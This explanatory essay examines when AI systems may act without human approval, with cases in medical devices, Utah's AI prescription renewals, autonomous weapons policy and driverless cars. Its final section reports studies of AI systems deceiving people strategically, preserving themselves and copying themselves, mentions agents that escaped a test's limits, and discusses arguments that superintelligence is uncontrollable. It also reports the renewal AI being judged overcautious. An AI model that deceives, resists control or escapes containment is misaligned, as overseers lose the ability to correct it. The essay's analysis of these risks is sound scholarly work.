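Medical regulators already let some AI systems act before any clinician has looked at the case. One system can tell a patient with diabetes that they don't need to see an eye specialist for a year, and insulin pumps adjust doses while their users sleep. Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions as well.

### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

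The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. It must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
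3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how they built and tested it, and what information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine data, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts an event within 24 hours.

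The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026. A single answer from software can look more like an instruction than advice, but the agency no longer plans to enforce its rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Commissioner Marty Makary wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation" and that the agency did not first ask for public comment. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

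The exemption makes sense only if clinicians use their opportunity to check the software's advice. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, but mainly as a danger when time is short. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues faced no emergency, yet often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Congress made the exemption depend on what the software is intended to enable, so a program could qualify even if clinicians accept half of its wrong advice.

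Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the developer may need to show that it is safe and effective unless the FDA has chosen not to regulate that type. Eye-screening and insulin-delivery software both took this route because the first analyses images and the second analyses a stream of glucose readings.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software then refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another test in 12 months or reports that the images are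 too poor to use.

Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company that developed the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. The software detected 87 per cent of the people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss 13 of them and send about 80 people without it to a specialist.

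The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next annual test can often catch a case the system missed, but only if the patient returns. The system does not test for glaucoma or other diseases that an eye specialist might notice. The developer carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's results when clinics use it as directed.

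In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred. The difference was largely because the AI group could be tested during the visit, without a specialist there.

### Automated insulin delivery

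An insulin dose is harder to reverse than a screening result, but there is good evidence that pumps control glucose better when they adjust doses by themselves. In a six-month trial of 168 people, Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) found that an automated system raised the time people spent in their target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent of the day. In a control group whose pumps did not automate dosing in this way, the figure stayed at 59 per cent. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

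The FDA authorised that system's algorithm in December 2019 and created a regulatory category for similar controllers, with requirements for testing and safe communication with other devices. The user can switch to manual control, and the pump returns to preset doses if it loses the sensor's readings for long enough.

A device can be unsafe even if its algorithm is good. In 2024 the insulin pump manufacturer Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that could crash repeatedly and drain the pump's battery until insulin delivery stopped. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths.

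It is less clear who would pay for such injuries than it is with eye screening. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's design or labelling. Medtronic's first hybrid pump went through that approval in 2016, but the Tandem algorithm did not, so Tandem's users may find it easier to sue.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

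Utah instead lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month contract with the health technology company Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state promises not to enforce certain licensing laws while Doctronic keeps to the terms.

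Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. A doctor takes over if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for one.

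Not all of these drugs are low-risk. The original list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

Under the contract, doctors must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it is sent. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent in the second phase, which would be far less than the 100 per cent the contract requires.

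Seven months after the January 2026 launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 per cent of the time.

The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards, because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements and so could only raise the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, records that an independent evaluation has begun.

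When the AI passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, physicians considered it too cautious 31 per cent of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The AI would then approve more unsafe renewals as well as more safe ones, unless it also became better at telling them apart.

Around April, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. Doctors were approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence about what the AI would do alone. The contract's first year ended in October 2026, and the contract allows one extension of up to 12 months.

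Utah has approved AI for first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an app from Nolla Health can choose among preapproved skin treatments for adults with acne that is not severe. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. They then check a weekly sample.

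Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a device that needs FDA review. It appears to be a device under the FDA's test, because it analyses photographs of the face and serves patients directly. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program.

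The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would offer a clearer route. It would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Access and caution

Supporters of the Utah pilots argue that people are already suffering because they cannot get care. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription. Luis Wenus, who runs Nolla Health, thinks AI will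 matter most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive".

Critics reply that a renewal is also a chance to notice that a treatment has stopped working. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, but has since set up a working group with the board.

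Much of this dispute is about what to compare the AI with. It would be a poor substitute for an unhurried appointment with a blood pressure check. But Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and the AI at least asks questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison and considers whether to require access to patients' health records. A trial could compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits under AI renewal and ordinary renewal. Pavelle's figure for deaths cannot settle the dispute, partly because the obstacles he lists include drug prices that patients cannot afford, which faster renewal would not lower.

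### Decisions that states reserve for people

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI tool may approve care by itself but may not deny, delay or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. A similar Arizona law on denials took effect in July 2026.

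A doctor's signature alone would provide little protection. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. California's requirement to consider the individual patient should rule out such reviews if regulators check how reviewers spend their time.

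Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000.

Supporters of the restrictions can point to patients in crisis, for whom one bad reply may do irreversible harm. But the restrictions will leave some people with no therapy at all. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues found that an AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did, although staff monitored its messages. Utah, by contrast, has agreed to let a second company, Legion Health, use a chatbot to renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some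 Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

### A hospital's duties in the European Union

EU law also allows some medical AI to act alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

A hospital that uses such a system has to follow two laws. As Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, the Medical Device Regulation covers clinical safety and performance, while the AI Act adds requirements on matters such as transparency, bias and fundamental rights. Under the device regulation, the manufacturer states the software's intended purpose, and an independent body must certify most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Software that needs this certification is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, so the hospital has the deployer's duties under Article 26, including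 oversight and monitoring.

Dennstädt and colleagues list an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights among the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 27 of the AI Act requires one only for certain Annex III uses. Annex III includes emergency triage but not reading mammograms. A public hospital would therefore have to assess how a triage system affects fundamental rights and tell patients that it was using the system, but the Act would not require either step for a system that reads mammograms.

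Dennstädt and colleagues also give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed it. Hospitals may need the extra time. In a survey the paper cites, only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready.

### What the three cases have in common

The three American cases suggest five criteria for letting a medical system act alone, though none of the cases meets all of them perfectly.

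| Criterion | Eye screening | Insulin delivery | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One disease in a defined group | Control of glucose | Listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed |
| Measured error | Compared with expert readers | Randomised trials of glucose control | Compared with the company's own doctors |
| Reversible outcome | Usually, at the next test | Only if someone acts in time | Depends on the drug |
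| Route to a human | Referral to a specialist | Alarms and manual control | Doctor, on request or automatically |
| Party that accepts liability | Developer | Manufacturer, with legal limits on some claims | Doctronic, with insurance |

Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance explicitly covers its AI. The contract also preserves injured patients' right to sue the company.

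Reversibility seems to be the least essential criterion. An insulin overdose can kill, but so can a pump that has to wait for a sleeping patient's approval. It matters more whether patients do better with the machine than with the care they would otherwise get, counting any harm from delay.

### Testing the criteria on a general-purpose agent

Suppose a company offers an AI agent that interviews patients, diagnoses them, orders tests, prescribes and follows up. Its task is broad, which also makes its errors harder to measure. If testers see no serious error in $n$ independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. They would need roughly 3,000 cases without a serious error to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 600,000 to show this separately for each of 200 conditions. Measuring an average across all conditions would take far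 fewer cases, but the average could hide a dangerously high error rate for a rare disease.

Doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice rather than such a test, and then answer to a licensing board. Utah lists a similar model among its ideas for regulating medical AI, with an FDA evaluation, a "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. This is promising because a state could test an AI on many more cases than it could test a doctor on. But an AI that does well on common cases may fail on others that a good doctor would find easy, and the same fault could affect every patient who uses it.

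The agent may also change after testing. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy warns that an agent the FDA approves in January could work quite differently by July. US law lets developers get advance authorisation for planned changes to a device, but this does not cover unplanned changes.

Being able to refer a case to a human is less useful when the AI agent has to decide when to do so. In the NOHARM study, most of the severe errors were omissions, and an agent that misses a dangerous diagnosis has no reason to call a doctor about it. Letting patients ask for a doctor helps only those who suspect something is wrong. Random checks by clinicians, or by a separate AI system, could catch some of the remaining errors.

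Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a hospital that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk medical purpose can become its provider and take on all the provider's duties. The hospital may not expect this liability, and few hospitals could test such a system as thoroughly as its developer.

A regulator could instead grant the agent only narrow powers, even if it can discuss a wide range of topics. It might let the agent renew certain drugs, order certain tests and treat mild acne, and require evidence for each power. Even then, errors could carry over from one step to the next. An agent that mistook another skin disease for acne could prescribe an approved acne treatment and later renew it, staying within its powers each time. The regulator would therefore need to test whole courses of care as well as the separate steps.

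## Weapons and road vehicles: opposite policies on human control

Medical regulators mostly decide device by device how much a machine may do alone. For weapons and road vehicles, the US government has adopted general policies, and the two seem opposed. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that commanders and operators be able to exercise human judgement over the force an autonomous weapon uses. In 2018 the Department of Transportation announced that its vehicle rules would "no longer assume" a human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh compared the two policies and found that they differ more in their goals than in the controls they use.

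### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish controls by when people exercise them. Under direct control, a person approves, steers, overrides or stops the machine while it is working, on the spot or remotely. Under indirect control, people shape its behaviour beforehand, through design, testing, legal review and limits on use. They also count any ethical rules that developers build in for unavoidable accidents as indirect control, but they found that regulators had hardly developed such rules.

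| Type of control | Weapon | Road vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in the loop | An operator approves each strike | A person drives |
| Direct, on the loop | An operator can veto a missile interceptor's shot | A safety driver can take the wheel |
| Direct, remote | A pilot flies an armed drone from another country | A distant operator drives a car through roadworks |
| Indirect | Legal review, testing, limits on time and area | Permits, data recorders, limits on roads and weather |

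Direct control can be minimal. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a weapon that chooses its own target and gives the operator a short time to veto the attack. The operator is "on the loop", but nobody has specified how they should decide within that time, or what they should do if an enemy's weapon has no such delay.

### What the weapons directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The 2023 version requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not state what level is appropriate.

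The more specific requirements are mostly forms of indirect control. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them.

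Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. A person may not have time to approve each of these shots. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Firlej and Taeihagh found that under a similar waiver in the 2012 version, only the legal review was truly binding.

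Michael Horowitz, the official who led the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it sets requirements but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text does not support this, since it provides for weapons that attack while an operator only supervises. The word "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even some conventional weapons lack, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article recommends dropping the word and emphasising the judgement of the person who authorises force before launch.

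The United States has avoided the word "control" for a similar reason. Firlej and Taeihagh report that US officials considered it misleading and too restrictive because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The US delegation to the United Nations (UN) talks pointed out that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. This criticism of direct control is fair, and the experiments on clinicians support it. But "appropriate judgement" is at least as vague as "control", and the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate.

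### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which set a deadline of 3 September, and a review every year after that. In mid-August, the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. (The Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War.)

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander who reviews the results of attacks and withdraws a faulty weapon could meet this definition without approving any individual attack. The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI.

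The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the preceding dispute, in which the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. A supplier's veto is a form of indirect control, and the two sides disagreed about who should have that control. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, but removing the company's limits makes the government's own limits more important.

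Congress may set some of those limits. As NOTUS reported in June, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and require the military to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the bill did not explain what that judgment should involve. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

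Meanwhile the armed forces are preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department has now set deadlines for planning it.

### A decision for each attack, or a decision beforehand

Article 36, the campaign group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Such a review gives humans only indirect control, so the group also asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, explained that the phrase appealed to people because "control" seemed more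 precise than the "loop" and less passive than "judgment", while "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of the control. By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Peter Asaro calls for direct control, with a human decision shortly before each attack. He argues that killing is legitimate only if a human has considered the particular case. Mark Roorda argues for indirect control through NATO's targeting procedures, in which staff set objectives, study possible targets, compare weapons, plan the mission and assess the results.

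Much depends on how long the facts behind a decision remain true. Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilians in an area, and that the chance of some arriving is constant at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that nobody has arrived after $t$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the chance is 99 per cent after six minutes but only 30 per cent after 12 hours. Roorda's position is therefore reasonable for a weapon that strikes within minutes, or in a place where civilians very rarely go, such as the open sea. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a town overnight, unless the weapon itself can reliably detect civilians. The directive's limits on time and area therefore matter more than its phrase about judgement.

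Asaro's requirement would take up officers' time. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped the US military carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. If each target needed an hour of one officer's attention, the military would have needed about 42 officers on duty at all times. A powerful army can supply that many, so the volume of attacks alone does not excuse hurried approval. But in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. A person who approves a strike using the same outdated list is unlikely to catch the mistake.

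Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument and report to a conference due in November 2026. The group's 2025 drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States uses, with "control", the word campaigners use. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to encourage the group to finish its work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. At the end of 2025, no treaty specifically restricted autonomous weapons.

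### How cars lost their safety drivers

The Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance treated safety drivers as a secondary precaution for the testing period. A safety driver was on board when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe that year. Firlej and Taeihagh found that states took four approaches to human drivers at the time. Some had no rule, while others, such as Illinois, required a driver who was ready to take control. California allowed an empty driver's seat if a remote operator could communicate with the car. Florida, Arizona and several other states did not require a human driver in the vehicle.

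States that allowed cars to operate without a human driver generally required other safeguards. Depending on the state, a company might need a permit, a device that records data before a crash, automatic crash notification, or a car that could bring itself to a safe stop. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that no state required even a "vision test" to check that the software recognised pedestrians and traffic signs.

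Indirect control has since become stricter in some places. As of 2025, manufacturers still certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency had to approve the driving software first. But companies had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate defects and seek recalls. California requires separate permits for testing, for driverless operation and for carrying passengers. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas, which had been more permissive, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

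Restricting a car to its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and times of day for which engineers designed it, replaces part of what the driver used to do. When the car reaches the edge of this domain or something fails, it should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and come to a stable stop. Brettin and colleagues warn that this manoeuvre can itself be unsafe if the car misreads its surroundings. This happened in San Francisco in October 2023, after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits.

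People still help from a distance. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes in real time. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice when it can't handle a situation, but the car still does the driving. Remote assistance tolerates a slow connection better because the person doesn't have to brake over the network. But it can become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the cars blocked traffic while they waited.

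Firlej and Taeihagh observe that California's arrangement resembles the weapons directive. Both rely mainly on testing and design, with human intervention as a last resort. However, weapons designers must preserve room for human judgement, while car designers may remove the human if the car is safe enough without one.

### Are driverless cars safer?

The best published evidence comes from Waymo. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, compared the crashes of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes.

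These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. They also measure the whole service, including remote assistance, so they do not show how the cars would perform without it. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. The results apply only to Waymo, on the roads and in the weather where it operated. Even so, reporting differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap in serious crashes, which are hard to hide.

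There is much less evidence on deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States. A company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, according to the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure.

A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that December. No child had been hurt, so the crash statistics would not have shown the problem.

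### What could justify the difference

Five differences between weapons and cars might justify opposite policies on human control. The surgical robot that stitches bowel along a line the surgeon has marked is a useful test case for each difference, because surgery wounds people to help them.

The most obvious difference is the system's aim, since a weapon is meant to destroy its target and a car is meant to harm nobody. The directive's exemptions suggest that aim matters, because a weapon that shoots down missiles faces less review than one that attacks people. By this criterion, the surgeon doesn't need to approve each of the robot's stitches, because the robot is meant to help the patient. But the stitches could still fail, so the robot's aim alone doesn't determine how closely the surgeon should watch.

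Consent is a weaker reason for treating weapons and cars differently. Enemy soldiers and nearby civilians have not agreed to the risk of an autonomous weapon. Passengers have agreed to the risk of a driverless car, but pedestrians have not. The difference is at most that pedestrians can vote for the politicians who permit the cars, while foreign civilians have no say over a US weapon. A surgical patient can agree to a robot in advance and can usually choose a human surgeon instead. Consent therefore supports giving surgical robots more autonomy than cars, which is the reverse of current practice.

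A better reason for the opposite policies is that errors are easier to measure on the road than in war. Driverless cars repeat the same task over millions of miles, and public records of human crashes provide a comparison. Errors in war are harder even to define. The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. To count such errors, someone must investigate who died and what the commander intended, often in enemy-held territory.

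The robot is closer to the car in this respect. A leaking bowel join usually shows within days, and researchers can randomly assign patients to the robot or a surgeon. If surgeons' joins leaked in 5 per cent of cases, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 7.5 per cent. A hospital with favourable results from such a trial could reasonably relax its supervision, but until then the surgeon should watch every stitch.

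Weapons and cars can both kill in an instant, so reversibility does not distinguish them. Human supervision is more useful when mistakes are reversible, although people tend to demand it most strongly for irreversible ones. If a surgical robot places a bad stitch, the surgeon can stop it and redo the stitch during the operation. A passenger who notices that a car has failed to detect a pedestrian can probably do nothing in time.

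The last difference is that weapons face an adversary. People sometimes obstruct driverless cars, as protesters in San Francisco did in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, but they rarely try to make the cars kill. An enemy has a strong incentive to find inputs that make a weapon fail, and a trick that works on one weapon may work on all weapons with the same software. A weapon's past performance is therefore a poor guide to its future performance. In a letter about the revision of the directive, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident. He also asked how the new version would prevent American troops' own weapons from attacking them.

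Facing an adversary is a good reason for caution, but not necessarily for direct human control. An enemy who can deceive a weapon's sensors can also jam the link to its operator or deceive the operator with the same false picture. As War on the Rocks notes, the US military expects to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. Requiring last-minute approval for every attack there would in effect ban these weapons whenever the link was down. Some people would welcome that. People who oppose such a ban have to rely on limits set before launch, such as a small area, a short time and targets that are unlikely to be civilian.

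An operating theatre normally has no adversary, so trial results should remain a good guide to a surgical robot's performance as long as the robot and the patients stay similar to those in the trial. The exception is a hacker who reaches the robot through the hospital's network. The surgeon's stop button should therefore cut power to the instruments without relying on the network or the robot's software.

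## Controllability as a condition for building or using a system

A stop button that cuts the power will halt a surgical robot, but some machines may have no equivalent. Bainbridge thought that engineers should not build an industrial process if neither people nor automatic safeguards could prevent unacceptable harm. Some ethicists, computer scientists and politicians now reason in a similar way about AI. Before asking who will supervise a system, they ask whether anyone may build or use it at all. Their argument is roughly:

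1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk from a system that no one can stop or correct in time.
2. Some advanced AI systems may be of this kind.
3. Developers choose whether to release a system, and they are in the best position to find out whether people can control it.
4. So developers must show that a system is controllable before anyone uses it.

Medical practice conflicts with the first premise as stated. Nobody can recall a pill after a patient swallows it, and some gene therapies are permanent. Regulators approve such treatments because trials have measured the risk and because any harm falls mostly on people who agreed to that risk. The premise is more plausible when nobody has measured the risk well or when the harm could spread to people who never consented.

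The evidence for the second premise is suggestive but weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Several studies found AI systems strategically deceiving people, but the two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study gave strong reason to think its results would hold in real use. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

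The conclusion may also come too late, because a system can do harm before its release. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister after a company's AI agents escaped the limits of a test. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. If a test can cause harm, developers need to show that they can contain a system before they test it.

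### Four ways to stop a car

Some people doubt that developers of the most advanced systems could ever meet such a condition. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
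| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Under explicit control, the car does exactly what the passenger asks, even if that could kill them. The passenger may end up healthier under delegated control, but the car makes the decisions. Yampolskiy regards the two intermediate types of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, and concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

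Yampolskiy thinks this conflict grows with a system's abilities, because a more capable system makes more decisions for itself and people do not control those decisions. People would have no control over a fully autonomous system, but if they kept full control, the system could not use abilities that exceed theirs. Yampolskiy adds that a less intelligent agent cannot permanently control a more intelligent one, because anything we built to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and we would then have to control that too.

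Yampolskiy also offers two short proofs. The first concerns explicit control. If someone gives a machine the order "Disobey!", it fails to comply whether it obeys or refuses. The second concerns prediction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

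### What the impossibility argument leaves open

The first proof is less damaging than it looks because it only rules out a machine that obeys every possible order, which no employee could do either. A passenger needs the car to obey only a short list of orders, such as "stop", which involves no paradox.

The second proof shows that we cannot predict everything a superintelligence would decide, but we may not need to in order to control it. A chess player who cannot predict a stronger program's moves can still close the program. They only need to predict that closing it will work. That prediction might fail for a superintelligence that had reasons to keep running, so this reply is much more convincing for today's systems than for the superintelligence Yampolskiy has in mind.

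Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable and leaves most of the cases in between for later work. General impossibility results often leave such cases open. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yet in 2009 engineers completed a proof that the operating-system kernel seL4, which they had designed to make the proof feasible, met its specification. Nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network, but Rice's theorem is not the reason.

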